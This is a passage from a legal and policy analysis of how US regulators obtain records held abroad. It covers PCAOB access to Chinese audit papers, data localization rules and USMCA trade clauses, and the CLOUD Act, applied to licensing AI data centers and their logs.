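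Auditors in China registered with the PCAOB, but registration did not give the board access to their records. The board reported in 2021 that it had never been able to fully inspect an accounting firm based in mainland China, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*.

Several Chinese laws restricted foreign regulators' access to audit papers. Rules from 2009 on overseas listings required auditors to store their papers in mainland China and get approval before sending sensitive ones abroad. Auditors who handed over papers also risked prosecution under the state secrets law. Since March 2020, Article 177 of China's Securities Law has barred foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China. It also bars people and organizations from sending documents about securities business out of the country without government approval.

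Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits all organizations and individuals in the country, not just financial firms, from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. It could apply to a data center's logs, although a foreign licensing regulator might argue that it is not a law enforcement body.

Together these laws worked as both localization laws and blocking statutes. They allowed disclosure with official approval, so the Chinese government could grant access to the files without repealing the laws, but the auditors could not grant it themselves.

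US officials first tried to punish the auditors. In 2012 the SEC charged the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks with refusing to hand over papers for fraud investigations, and in January 2014 an SEC administrative judge ordered a six-month ban for four of them. The ban never took effect, and the four firms settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, after the Chinese securities regulator had begun to pass papers to the SEC. Those papers helped with individual investigations, but PCAOB inspectors still could not choose audits and examine them for themselves.

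### The delisting law and the 2022 agreement

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which shifted the consequences to companies that use auditors US regulators can't fully inspect. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting or investigating accounting firms in that country. Companies that use those firms must first make extra disclosures in their annual reports. As enacted, the law required the SEC to ban trading in their securities in the United States after three consecutive years without full access.

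The PCAOB (2021) made this finding for mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so the trading ban could begin in 2024. In August 2022 the board signed an agreement on inspections and investigations with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board's staff spent that fall inspecting two firms in Hong Kong to test whether the agreement worked.

TMTPost reported that the PCAOB chose the firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. Inspectors saw complete audit papers, could keep the information they needed, and could interview and take testimony from the people who had worked on the audits. These terms blocked several ways a government could appear to cooperate while withholding the important records, such as steering inspectors to a harmless file or removing pages.

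On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB (2022) announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier findings. Later that month, Congress shortened the period of refusal that would trigger a ban from three years to two. In 2023, China replaced its 2009 rules and dropped a requirement that Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections.

The access led to the PCAOB's first inspection reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which its *All International Updates* lists for May 2023. It also led to fines totaling $7.9 million, which the board imposed on three China-based firms and four individuals in November 2023.

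The agreement was still operating in October 2026, but under strain. PCAOB Chairman Demetrios Logothetis watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese officials in Beijing as Washington increased its scrutiny of the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). It was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side insisted it would not lower its inspection standards.

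### Why the threat worked

The PCAOB credits the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act for China's agreement to allow audit inspections, and the timing supports this. China agreed 20 months after the law passed, following more than 15 years of failed requests. Other motives are hard to rule out, since Chinese technology shares had fallen steeply by 2022 and Beijing had its own reasons to reassure investors.

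The most important difference from the earlier attempts was probably the target. A ban on four accounting firms would have hurt Chinese companies indirectly, while the new law threatened the companies themselves with delisting. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* put the number at risk in the hundreds. Those companies could not authorize disclosure either, but the Chinese government could, and it cared about their access to American investors.

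The threat was also hard to bargain away. Once the PCAOB made its finding for enough years in a row, the SEC had to impose the ban, even under a chair friendlier to China. By contrast, the SEC may act against a swap dealer whose conditional opinion never becomes a full one, but it does not have to.

The approach also depended on companies wanting to stay listed in the United States. On August 12, 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced plans to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for Beijing to agree, since American inspectors could then ask to see fewer politically sensitive audits. If so, the United States gained access to the remaining companies' files but lost its claim to some of the most sensitive ones.

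Finally, the United States had to be willing to carry out the threat, even though a ban would have hurt American investors who owned shares in these companies. A regulator will find such a threat hard to make if it needs the foreign company as much as the company needs the market. This may be why the SEC was so patient with foreign swap dealers, whose sudden withdrawal would have disrupted a market it was trying to protect.

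### When the promise fails

| | Foreign brokers | Foreign swap dealers | Auditors in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about foreign law | The broker can either copy its records to the United States or send them on demand | Foreign law may block access, so the dealer must show that it does not | The foreign government can allow access if it chooses |
| When a conflict is likely to appear | When the broker makes its US copy, or when the SEC first demands records | Before registration, or within 90 days of a change in the law | When inspectors ask for the papers |
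| Who loses if access fails | The broker | The dealer | The companies that use the auditor |
| Regulator's main response | Sue on the undertaking, or suspend or revoke registration | Deny or revoke registration | Report the lack of access, which starts the countdown to a trading ban |

The SEC's rule for swap dealers gives the earliest warning of a legal conflict, but it relies on a legal opinion that can become outdated. A foreign government might change its law a month after a lawyer correctly concludes that disclosure is lawful. The dealer then has up to 90 days to file a revised opinion, which is a long time if the regulator is in the middle of an investigation.

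Brokers agree in the undertaking to a two-week deadline, so the SEC does not have to argue over whether that deadline is reasonable. The undertaking does not resolve conflicts with foreign law, however. If a foreign government forbids the transfer, the SEC has to choose between punishing the broker and waiting. If the SEC sued to enforce the undertaking, it would face the kind of dispute that US courts have heard since *Rogers*, although the broker would find it harder to argue that it had not foreseen the conflict.

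A delisting threat puts pressure on the government blocking access, but it is slow and affects companies that may have done nothing wrong. Even on the shortened timeline, a trading ban takes two years, so the threat would be of little use to a regulator that needs 90 days of logs this month, though it suits one that wants regular inspections for years to come.

All of these penalties are also much less effective against a company that has decided to leave the market. Revoking its registration takes away something it no longer wants, and its old records remain abroad. The SEC would be in a much stronger position against a broker that had kept current copies in the United States, because it could get a court order for those copies.

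## Local storage rules and the trade agreements that limit them, 2008 to 2026

The SEC lets foreign brokers choose between keeping copies in the United States and promising to send them. Some governments instead require whole industries to store their records in the country. Companies object to the cost, and the United States has used trade agreements to stop other countries from imposing such rules. Finance was the difficult case because US regulators wanted to be able to impose the same rules themselves. They wanted this because of the 2008 financial crisis, above all the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers that September.

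### Lehman's records

Lehman Brothers consisted of 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries, according to a 2010 case study from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. A trade made by one entity could end up on another's books, and the parent company managed the group's cash.

After the parent filed for bankruptcy, its subsidiaries in Britain, Japan, Switzerland and elsewhere went through separate insolvency proceedings. The officials running each proceeding owed duties to that subsidiary's creditors, which could conflict with helping officials abroad. Yet they might need records that were now part of a proceeding in another country. According to the case study, coordination among the proceedings was "limited, at best".

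The obstacle here was the breakup of the group, whereas in the Swiss and Bahamian bank cases governments had forbidden disclosure. An order to a parent company is of little use once the parent no longer controls its subsidiaries. The same could happen to a licensed operator. If it went bankrupt, a French administrator might take over the French site and its logs, and the threat of losing a US license would mean little to someone closing the business down.

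Keeping copies in the United States would have solved only part of the problem. Lehman's court-appointed bankruptcy examiner faced about 350 billion pages of electronic records across a "patchwork" of "arcane" systems, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

### Finance and the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The United States and 11 other countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement, in February 2016. It prohibited governments from requiring companies to use local computing facilities, but the ban did not cover finance. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had argued for this exclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TPP Financial Services Data Flows*. They wanted to keep the option of requiring local storage because US regulators had been unable in 2008 and 2009 to get data they needed.

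Treasury Secretary Jack Lew defended the exclusion before a House committee in March 2016. SIFMA's *HFSC on International Financial System with Sec. Lew* (2016), a summary by a securities industry group, reports that he agreed localization is generally a trade barrier but said regulators at times "were cut off" from information during the crisis. He had told other committees that the independent regulators were responsible for the Treasury's position, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Treasury Working With Companies, Regulators On TPP Financial Data Issue*. Neither SIFMA nor the Congressional Research Service identifies the missing records or who withheld them, so it is hard to judge whether local storage would have helped.

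*Financial Data Does Not Need or Deserve Special Treatment in Trade Agreements* (2016), published by the think tank ITIF, argued that the exclusion was unnecessary because Congress had fixed the Lehman problem in the Dodd-Frank Act, its 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. It also cited the TPP's "prudential exception", which let governments break the agreement's other rules to protect the financial system. That exception does not fully replace an exclusion, because a government that relies on it may have to defend it before a trade panel, whereas an exclusion prevents the dispute from arising.

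Business groups and members of Congress wanted a solution before any vote on the agreement. On May 25, 2016, Lew proposed a compromise for future agreements, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes in four points:

1. Governments may not require local storage if their financial regulators can get the information from abroad.
2. They may not restrict data transfers that a financial company needs for its licensed business.
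3. Regulators must talk to a company, and give it a chance to comment or fix the problem, before they require local storage.
4. Governments can enforce these obligations against each other through dispute settlement.

ITIF's *TPP’s Financial Data Carve Out* (2016) welcomed this as a middle ground that made localization a last resort. But the TPP text was already final, so US officials planned to use a separate agreement on services. That agreement would not have covered Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, according to Jones Day's *Financial Services the Challenge of Data Flows* (2016). The United States withdrew from the TPP in January 2017, and the services talks stalled.

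### India's two rules

India imposed the kind of rule that US regulators had wanted to keep available, and gave much the same reason. On April 6, 2018, the country's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, ordered all payment companies to store their payment data "only in India". The bank explained in the order, *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), that it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, including data held by the companies' contractors. It gave the companies six months to comply. They had to report compliance by October 15 and submit a board-approved auditor's report by the end of the year.

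The order left foreign card networks unsure whether they could still process Indian payments on their global systems. The Reserve Bank of India (2019) answered in June that they could, but had to delete the data from their systems abroad and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. For cross-border payments, they could also keep a copy abroad. Foreign banks that already had permission to store banking data abroad could keep doing so, except for data on domestic payments.

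The Reserve Bank enforced the order by barring companies from signing up new customers in India. The bans took effect on May 1, 2021, for American Express and Diners Club, and on July 22 for Mastercard. Existing customers could keep using their cards. The bank lifted the last ban, on American Express, in August 2022, almost four years after the original deadline. Even large payment companies with strong commercial reasons to comply took years to satisfy the regulator.

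The stated purpose does not explain why the data must be stored only in India, since an inspector in Mumbai can read a server in Mumbai just as easily if another copy exists in Singapore. Exclusive storage adds control over who else can see the data. Companies can share payment data with overseas regulators only with the Reserve Bank of India's approval, depending on the nature and origin of the transaction, so a rule meant to guarantee one regulator's access also works as a blocking statute against others.

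Under a milder rule in India's company law, companies may keep their electronic accounts abroad but must back them up on servers in India. The original 2014 rule required backups "on a periodic basis". Since August 2022, companies have had to make them daily and keep the accounts accessible in India at all times.

| Rule | What must be in the country | Copies abroad |
|---|---|---|
| India: payment data | All data on domestic payments | Forbidden after processing |
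| India: company accounts | A daily backup | Allowed |
| Canada: bank records, before the 2021 change | The records, or at least a backup | Allowed |
| Canada: records of banks with qualifying foreign owners, since 2021 | Nothing, unless the regulator orders a copy | Allowed |

The payment rule requires exclusive localization, so a host country that applied the same rule to AI data centers would prevent operators from keeping a copy of the records in the home regulator's country. The accounts rule requires a domestic mirror, with India as the home regulator.

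### What localization costs

The OECD counted 100 data localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023, in *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*. More than two-thirds were of the strictest kind, which requires local storage and restricts sending the data abroad.

The best-known estimates of the economic damage come from *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), by the Brussels think tank ECIPE. It estimated how data rules reduce productivity in industries that use a lot of data, then fed the results into a model of world trade. If governments added economy-wide localization to the data rules they had already passed or proposed, GDP would be 0.8% lower in India and 1.1% lower in the EU. The simulations depend heavily on the assumed loss of productivity and do not isolate localization from the other rules. In 2015, the security firm Leviathan made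 a simpler comparison of cloud prices and found that companies in some countries would pay 30 to 60% more for computing if they had to buy it locally.

Neither estimate applies well to a rule for logs, because both mainly concern companies that have to move their computing or do without foreign suppliers. An operator can copy its logs to another country without moving its machines or customers.

At the telemetry rates measured on an academic cluster, 10,000 chips would produce at most about 268 terabytes in six years. Storing all of it would cost roughly $6,000 a month at $23 per terabyte per month, a common list price for cloud storage. The chips themselves cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff, security and legal advice would probably cost more than the storage, and detailed tracing would produce far more data.

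Canada's experience suggests that copying can still become expensive if a regulator asks for more than files, since a backup that can run a bank costs much more than one that an inspector can search. Its banking regulator wanted banks to be able to use the records effectively in Canada and, if necessary, to keep operating from them. Blakes' *USMCA To Remove "In Canada" Record-Keeping Requirements For Financial Institution Sectors* (2018) says this led to expensive duplicate facilities.

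### Article 17.18, the rule for banks

Lew's compromise became law in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect on July 1, 2020. Article 17.18 covers where financial companies keep their computers. Commentary from 2018, including Blakes' article, calls it Article 17.20, its number in an early text. The final version is in the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, the Canadian name for the treaty.

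An American-owned bank in Toronto might keep its ledgers in Ohio when the Canadian regulator would prefer them in Canada. The article works in four steps.

1. **Coverage.** The bank has to be a "covered person", which includes a financial institution controlled by someone from another member country. The servers must be ones it uses for its licensed business. Servers belonging to stock exchanges and clearing systems are outside the rule.
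2. **Access.** Canada may not require local servers as long as its regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the information in Ohio.
3. **Cure.** If they lack that access, Canada must give the bank a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem, to the extent practicable.
4. **Localization.** If the bank does not fix it, Canada may require it to use servers in Canada or in another jurisdiction.

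The treaty does not define the four adjectives in the second step, but their ordinary meanings are strict. Access is not immediate if the regulator has to wait 14 days, or direct if it has to go through a foreign ministry. If the same test applied to the French data center, SISSE's one-month review could be enough on its own for access to fall short, and the US regulator could insist on local storage unless the operator found a faster lawful route.

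The article lets governments protect privacy, provided they do not use privacy rules to get around it. They may also rely on the prudential exception, but not to avoid their obligations.

Canada had an extra year to change its law. The current text of the relevant section of the Government of Canada's *Bank Act* (2021) dates from June 30, 2021, the day before that year ended. It lets subsidiaries of foreign banks from countries with a listed trade agreement, and subsidiaries of certain other regulated foreign companies, keep their records outside Canada. Canadian-owned banks must still keep their records in Canada, except those of their foreign branches.

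Under the Bank Act, the banking regulator may still order an exempt bank to keep a copy of its records in Canada if the regulator lacks access to them, which the Act defines in the same terms as the treaty. The regulator must order a copy if the finance minister considers this to be in the national interest. Article 17.18 has no equivalent to the national-interest ground, so Canada would probably need one of the treaty's exceptions to defend an order made on that ground.

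### Article 19.12, the rule for everyone else

A company that rents out AI chips is not a financial institution, so its license would fall under Article 19.12, in the chapter on digital trade, which prohibits a government from requiring a company to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition for doing business there. The article makes no exception for cases where a regulator lacks access to records. If a US computing regulator could not get logs from a site in Ontario, it could not demand local storage on that ground alone, although a bank regulator could.

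The difference reflects who was represented in the trade negotiations. Financial regulators could cite the 2008 financial crisis and had the Treasury's support, while no government was licensing AI data centers.

A US regulator could still rely on several exceptions:

- The chapter does not apply to information that a government holds or processes, or that someone else holds on its behalf, nor to measures for collecting it.
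- A general exception, borrowed from the World Trade Organization's services agreement, permits measures necessary to enforce laws that are themselves consistent with the treaty. The government must not discriminate unfairly or use the measure as disguised protectionism.
- The security exception permits measures that a government itself considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

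The national security exception is the broadest, and the United States would be most likely to use it because its controls on AI chips already rest on national security. If it did, Canada and Mexico could make the same argument for their own localization rules. The TPP also had an exception for legitimate public policy objectives, which the USMCA's negotiators left out of Article 19.12.

Canada and Mexico are also unlikely to challenge a US license condition on behalf of an American company. Only governments can bring disputes under this chapter, and neither country has much reason to defend an American operator against its own regulator. Canada would have more reason to bring a dispute on behalf of a Canadian operator that wanted a US license.

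The USMCA's future became less certain on July 1, 2026, when the United States declined at the first joint review to extend it in its current form, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). The treaty remains in force until July 1, 2036, and the three countries will review it every year unless they agree to extend it. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, supports renewal and calls the agreement a foundation for North American digital trade. In early December the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said an interim deal might be possible at the coming G20 summit, according to EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026). *Reimagining the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement for a New Era of Global Competition* (Migeed and Meiman Hock, 2026) reported that the talks were still deadlocked on December 4 and that US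 officials were already collecting comments for the 2027 review.

US support for such clauses has also weakened. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped backing a ban on localization in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies.

### Does a copy count?

Suppose a US license required every operator to keep a current copy of its logs on a server in the United States but let it store the originals anywhere. Applying this requirement to a Canadian or Mexican company would probably breach Article 19.12, unless an exception covered it. The article does not exempt copies, and an operator cannot keep a copy in the country without using a storage device there.

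The history of the treaty supports this reading. Canada's old bank rule was close to a copy-only rule, since a backup in the country was enough. The US government still listed it as a trade barrier in 2018 and made removing it a priority in the negotiations, according to Blakes. The US would therefore find it awkward to argue now that the treaty does not cover copy-only rules. Canada's new law also treats an order to keep a copy as needing justification.

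The best counterargument comes from the digital trade chapter's definition of a computing facility, which covers servers and storage devices that process or store information "for commercial use". If an operator kept a mirror solely for the regulator, the United States could argue that the mirror is not for commercial use. No panel has ruled on this point. The argument would be weaker if the operator also used the mirror for billing or planning.

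A regulator can avoid most of this uncertainty by storing the copy itself. If operators had to send their logs to the regulator every week, and the regulator kept them on its own servers, the exclusion for government information would probably apply. Operators would not need a server in the United States, but the regulator would have to protect a large store of sensitive commercial data.

A storage rule could also let companies choose between keeping records in the country and signing an undertaking to provide them on request, as Rule 17a-7 does for brokers. A company that can sign the undertaking would not have to keep anything in the country as a condition of doing business. But an operator whose host country forbids disclosure would have no real choice.

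The United States has no trade agreement with the United Arab Emirates or the EU that contains a clause like Article 19.12. The Emirates and the EU therefore could not use such a clause to challenge a US mirror requirement for the sites in Abu Dhabi and France, and the United States could not use one to challenge their storage rules. The United States could challenge a Canadian or Mexican rule that kept an operator's logs in the country, but it would have to negotiate if France or the Emirates adopted one. An operator bound by a French or Emirati rule would have only the copy at the site, exposed to the kind of damage that struck Gulf data centers in March 2026.

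## The Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act, 2013 to 2026

In 2013, Microsoft refused to hand over e-mails sought in a US drug investigation because it had stored them in Ireland. The dispute lasted more than four years and ended only after Congress passed the CLOUD Act. Daskal (2026) says in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that the Act is often mischaracterized as creating a new surveillance power. The Act would be of little use to a licensing regulator, and the older law it amended could even stop an operator from answering the regulator.

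### One e-mail account in Dublin

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how US authorities obtain e-mails and other data from the companies that store them. In 2013 a magistrate judge in New York found probable cause to believe that someone was using a Microsoft e-mail account for drug trafficking. The judge issued a warrant for everything about the account in Microsoft's possession, custody or control.

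Microsoft produced the user's name, network address and telephone number, which it kept in the United States. The messages were in Dublin because Microsoft usually stored e-mail in the data center nearest to where users said they lived, which it did not verify. Microsoft's staff could open the messages from the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, but the company argued that the warrant did not apply to data stored abroad.

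The trial court rejected Microsoft's argument and held the company in contempt. In 2016 the Second Circuit reversed. US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in the Stored Communications Act.

The Second Circuit also distinguished Microsoft from the companies in older subpoena cases such as *Marc Rich*, which had to produce their own business records. It said it had never upheld a subpoena for something held abroad by a company that was "merely a caretaker" for a person with a privacy interest in it. An operator's logs are much closer to Marc Rich's business records than to a customer's e-mail, so this reasoning would favor a licensing regulator.

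Other courts reached the opposite result. In 2017 a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania ordered Google to produce data from its worldwide network. Google's system split files into pieces and moved them automatically among countries, and only a legal team in the United States could retrieve them. The judge reasoned that the search would take place in Pennsylvania, where the FBI would read the copies. He also worried that prosecutors had no alternative, since "no one knows which country to ask". In the Microsoft case, they could have asked Ireland for help under a treaty.

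The Justice Department told Congress that the 2016 ruling had badly hurt investigations. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the Microsoft case, but less than a month after the oral argument, Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a spending bill. The president signed the bill on March 23, 2018, and prosecutors obtained a new warrant for the same e-mails. On April 17 the Court declared the case moot and vacated the lower courts' rulings, so the Second Circuit's remark about caretakers is no longer binding.

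### What the CLOUD Act changed

The CLOUD Act's central change is a single sentence, now section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires certain providers to meet their existing duties to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records, whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The duties apply only to data in the provider's possession, custody or control.

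The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) maintains that the CLOUD Act gave law enforcement no new authority to acquire data and brought no new companies under US jurisdiction. The department has an interest in playing down the law's reach, but the law's text largely supports this claim. However, Microsoft lost a defense that had worked in the Second Circuit. In a guide mainly for readers outside the United States, the legal scholars Swire and Daskal argue that the Supreme Court would probably have rejected that defense anyway.

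The Act covers providers of electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer computer storage or processing to the public.

A company that rents AI chips to anyone who signs up sells processing to the public, so the Act almost certainly covers it. An AI developer that trains its own models on its own machines does not offer that computing to the public. A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling does not offer computing to the public either. A company that leases an entire site to one tenant is harder to classify, because a court would have to decide whether a single negotiated contract counts as a service to the public.

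### Warrants, court orders and subpoenas

Under the Stored Communications Act, part of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code (2018), what the government needs to obtain data depends on which data it wants.

The statute lets the government obtain some stored content with only a subpoena if it notifies the customer first. In practice, the Justice Department gets a warrant for the content of communications, and Swire and Daskal say the Supreme Court now effectively requires one. At an AI data center, content would include the training data a customer uploads. It would probably also include the finished model, because the statute covers material created by processing what customers send.

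**Basic subscriber records** include the customer's name and address, session times and lengths, the types of service used, temporary network addresses, and the means of payment. An agency can get them with an administrative subpoena, a written demand that it issues under a statute without going to a judge first. It does not have to notify the customer.

The government generally needs a warrant, a court order or the customer's consent to obtain other customer records. To get a court order, it must present specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

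An agency can also ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days while it seeks a court order or other legal process, and can renew the request for another 90 days. The provision does not mention criminal investigations, so a regulator could probably use it to stop an operator from deleting its logs, but it does not require the operator to keep a copy in another country.

### What a licensing regulator would get

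Swire and Daskal write that the CLOUD Act "narrowly applies only to criminal investigations," which is right about inspections but too simple for records that identify customers. On their view, a regulator could ignore the Act and get an operator's logs with an ordinary subpoena or a license condition.

The Act gives nobody the power to enter a data center, require regular reports or make an operator create logs it does not already keep. A regulator would have to get those powers from a licensing statute.

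The limit to criminal investigations is less strict than Swire and Daskal suggest. An administrative subpoena authorized by any federal or state statute can obtain basic subscriber records, even without a criminal case. Section 2713 extends the duty of disclosure to records stored abroad. If Congress gave a licensing agency subpoena power, the agency could probably use it to get customers' names, login times and payment details held in Abu Dhabi. The power would come from the licensing statute, but the CLOUD Act would prevent the operator from objecting merely because the records were abroad.

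Schwartz (2018) points out in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* that the Stored Communications Act does not cover various information a business gathers about its customers for its own purposes. An operator's chip inventories, power readings and staff entry logs fall even further outside the Act because they are not about customers. But the Act does cover any "record or other information pertaining to" a customer of the service. A scheduler log that lists jobs by account fits that wording, even though the operator made it to run its machines.

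Section 2702 of the Act also prohibits a company that offers computing to the public from knowingly giving a government agency any record about a customer, unless an exception applies. A license condition is not among the exceptions. An operator could therefore promise its scheduler logs to a US regulator even though US law forbids it to hand them over. The ban probably also covers logs from foreign sites, at least if the company delivers them in the United States.

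The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing customer records does not cover disclosure to foreign governments, the Congressional Research Service notes, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a US federal or state body. The Act would therefore let an American operator voluntarily give a customer's job records to an Emirati ministry, but not to the US licensing agency.

There are several ways around the ban:

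- Congress could add an exception for licensing to the Stored Communications Act, which would be the most reliable solution.
- The license could require operators to get their customers' consent, which the Act accepts. A court might question whether a clause in standard terms is enough, and operators would have to amend existing contracts. In Europe, consent would raise the same data protection problems that banks described to the SEC.
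- The regulator could start with totals for the whole site, such as chip-hours per day. These probably do not count as records about any one customer.
- The operator could show its logs to a private auditor, since the ban covers only disclosure to government agencies. If the auditor then passed customer records to the regulator, a customer could argue that the auditor was working for the government.

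An operator might also rely on an exception for disclosures "necessarily incident" to providing its service, because it could not operate without a license, but a cautious operator would want a firmer legal basis.

The table shows how the rules would apply to an operator that sells computing to the public and is under US jurisdiction.

| Records | Instrument | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational records about machines and staff, such as chip inventories and power readings | License condition or ordinary subpoena | Licensing regulator, prosecutors, parties to lawsuits |
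| Customer usage records: names, login times, network addresses, payments | Subpoena, including an administrative one | Grand juries and agencies with subpoena power under a statute |
| Customer usage records: jobs and chips assigned to each account | Court order, warrant or customer consent | Criminal investigators; a regulator only with consent or a new exception |
| Customer content | Warrant, or customer consent | Criminal investigators; a regulator only with consent |

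For the sites in Abu Dhabi and France, a regulator with subpoena power could get the suspected customer's login times, network addresses and payment details, which might be enough to identify the undisclosed third party. It could not subpoena the job-by-job scheduler log. Willful violations of US export controls are crimes, so prosecutors could seek a court order for that log if they opened an investigation. Otherwise the regulator would need the suspected customer's consent, ideally given when the customer signed up.

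### Conflicts with foreign law

The CLOUD Act gave providers a new way to challenge a demand for content that conflicts with foreign law. A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking a foreign country's law. The provider normally has 14 days to file. The court weighs eight factors, including the likely foreign penalties, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the data in time by less harmful means. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to produce them.

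This motion is available only if the foreign country has signed an executive agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights. For other countries, courts apply the older comity analysis, which the Act preserved. An operator at the French site would therefore still make the arguments from *Aérospatiale*. The motion applies only to content, so it does not cover scheduler logs.

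Under an executive agreement, each country removes legal barriers that would stop its companies from answering certain orders from the other. A British detective, for instance, can send an order directly to an American e-mail company instead of going through the US government. An order must concern a serious crime and target a particular person or account, and a judge or other independent authority must be able to review it. Foreign orders may not target Americans or people in the United States. The agreements do not require companies to comply, so any duty to disclose must come from the law of the country issuing the order.

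Only Britain and Australia have CLOUD Act agreements with the United States. According to Lawfare, Britain signed in 2019 and its agreement took effect in 2022, while Australia signed in 2021 and its agreement took effect in 2024. The United States renewed the British agreement in November 2024, according to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a Canadian policy paper. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* page shows that talks with the EU resumed in March 2023, and Canada has been negotiating since March 2022. Daskal reported in March 2026 that both sets of talks had stalled. The Justice Department's page mentions no Gulf country.

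A CLOUD Act agreement with France or the Emirates would be of little use to a licensing regulator, because the Justice Department says such agreements cannot be used for civil, administrative or commercial inquiries. A separate agreement between regulators, like the ones the SEC negotiated, would be more useful.

It is hard to establish how often US demands reach content stored abroad, and the best published figure covers requests in the other direction. Britain sent American providers more than 20,000 requests in two years under its agreement with the United States, according to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, which opposes a similar agreement for Canada. Most were for live interception rather than stored data. The Justice Department had expected such agreements to matter more for foreign requests to the United States than for American requests abroad, because American companies hold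 so much of the world's data. The British total is therefore weak evidence of how often US warrants reach servers in Dublin or Paris.

### Three ways to build a cloud

Section 2713 made the location of data less important, but a provider must still have possession, custody or control of the data. Schwartz describes three cloud designs that affect whether a provider meets this requirement.

In a **data shard** cloud, such as the Google network in the Pennsylvania case, software splits files into pieces and moves them among countries. In a **data localization** cloud, the provider keeps the data in one country or region, and in a complete version only people in that region can open it. The Irish e-mail system was a partial version, because Microsoft's American staff could open the messages.

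A **data trust** cloud also keeps data in one country or region, but gives an independent company sole control over access to it. Microsoft Cloud Germany was the only example in 2018. It stored customers' data in Frankfurt and Magdeburg, where the German company T-Systems held the encryption keys. Microsoft supplied the software but could see customer data only for limited purposes such as maintenance, with T-Systems' permission and under its supervision.

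| Design | Customer content | Operator's own logs |
|---|---|---|
| Data shard | A US warrant very likely works, since no foreign country has a clear claim to the data | A US order very likely works |
| Data localization | A warrant works if the provider has control, but the provider can cite foreign law, with a stronger case if only local staff have access | An order works if headquarters can obtain the logs, subject to foreign law |
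| Data trust | The provider can argue that it lacks control and refer investigators to the trustee | An order works only if the operator kept the logs out of the trust |

Schwartz analyzed only demands for customers' data, so the last column extends his reasoning to logs.

Schwartz thinks the American provider in a data trust would have a strong defense because it would hold only encrypted data and its contract would forbid it to seek access to anything more. The defense would be weaker if the provider could end the contract at will and get the keys back, because a US court might then find that it had a legal right to the data. Investigators could turn to the trustee, but they would need US jurisdiction over it, and it could object that disclosure would break its own country's law.

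The Abu Dhabi site resembles a localization cloud, unless a local partner runs the scheduler and does not share the logs. The arrangement then works like a data trust, even if nobody designed it to frustrate US orders. A license could let an operator place customer content in a trust, which may reassure European customers worried about US access. The same license could require the operator to keep the scheduler logs where its own staff can retrieve them.

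### Foreign owners and joint ventures

The CLOUD Act applies only to companies under US jurisdiction, which clearly include those based in the United States. For a foreign company, courts look at how much business it has deliberately directed at the United States, including whether it seeks American customers and how many use its service. Swire and Daskal say the Act does not reach a European company that operates only in Europe. They add that US courts cannot issue a warrant to a company outside the country, so content held by a French operator might be out of reach even if it had many American customers.

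A license would help more here than the CLOUD Act does. The regulator could require a foreign operator to accept US jurisdiction and name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, as the SEC requires of foreign swap dealers.

The CLOUD Act has no special rule for joint ventures. A court would have to decide which company is the provider, whether it is under US jurisdiction, and whether it controls the records. If a joint venture ran the Abu Dhabi site and signed up the customers, it would probably be the provider, and an American company with a minority stake might have no duty to produce anything under the Act.

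This could help a licensing regulator. The ban on giving customer records to US agencies applies to providers, so it might not bind an American shareholder that is not a provider. If the joint venture agreement gave the shareholder a right to the scheduler logs, and Emirati law allowed the transfer, the shareholder might be able to give them to the regulator without each customer's consent. A court could still decide that the two companies were providing the service together.

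### When customers hold the keys

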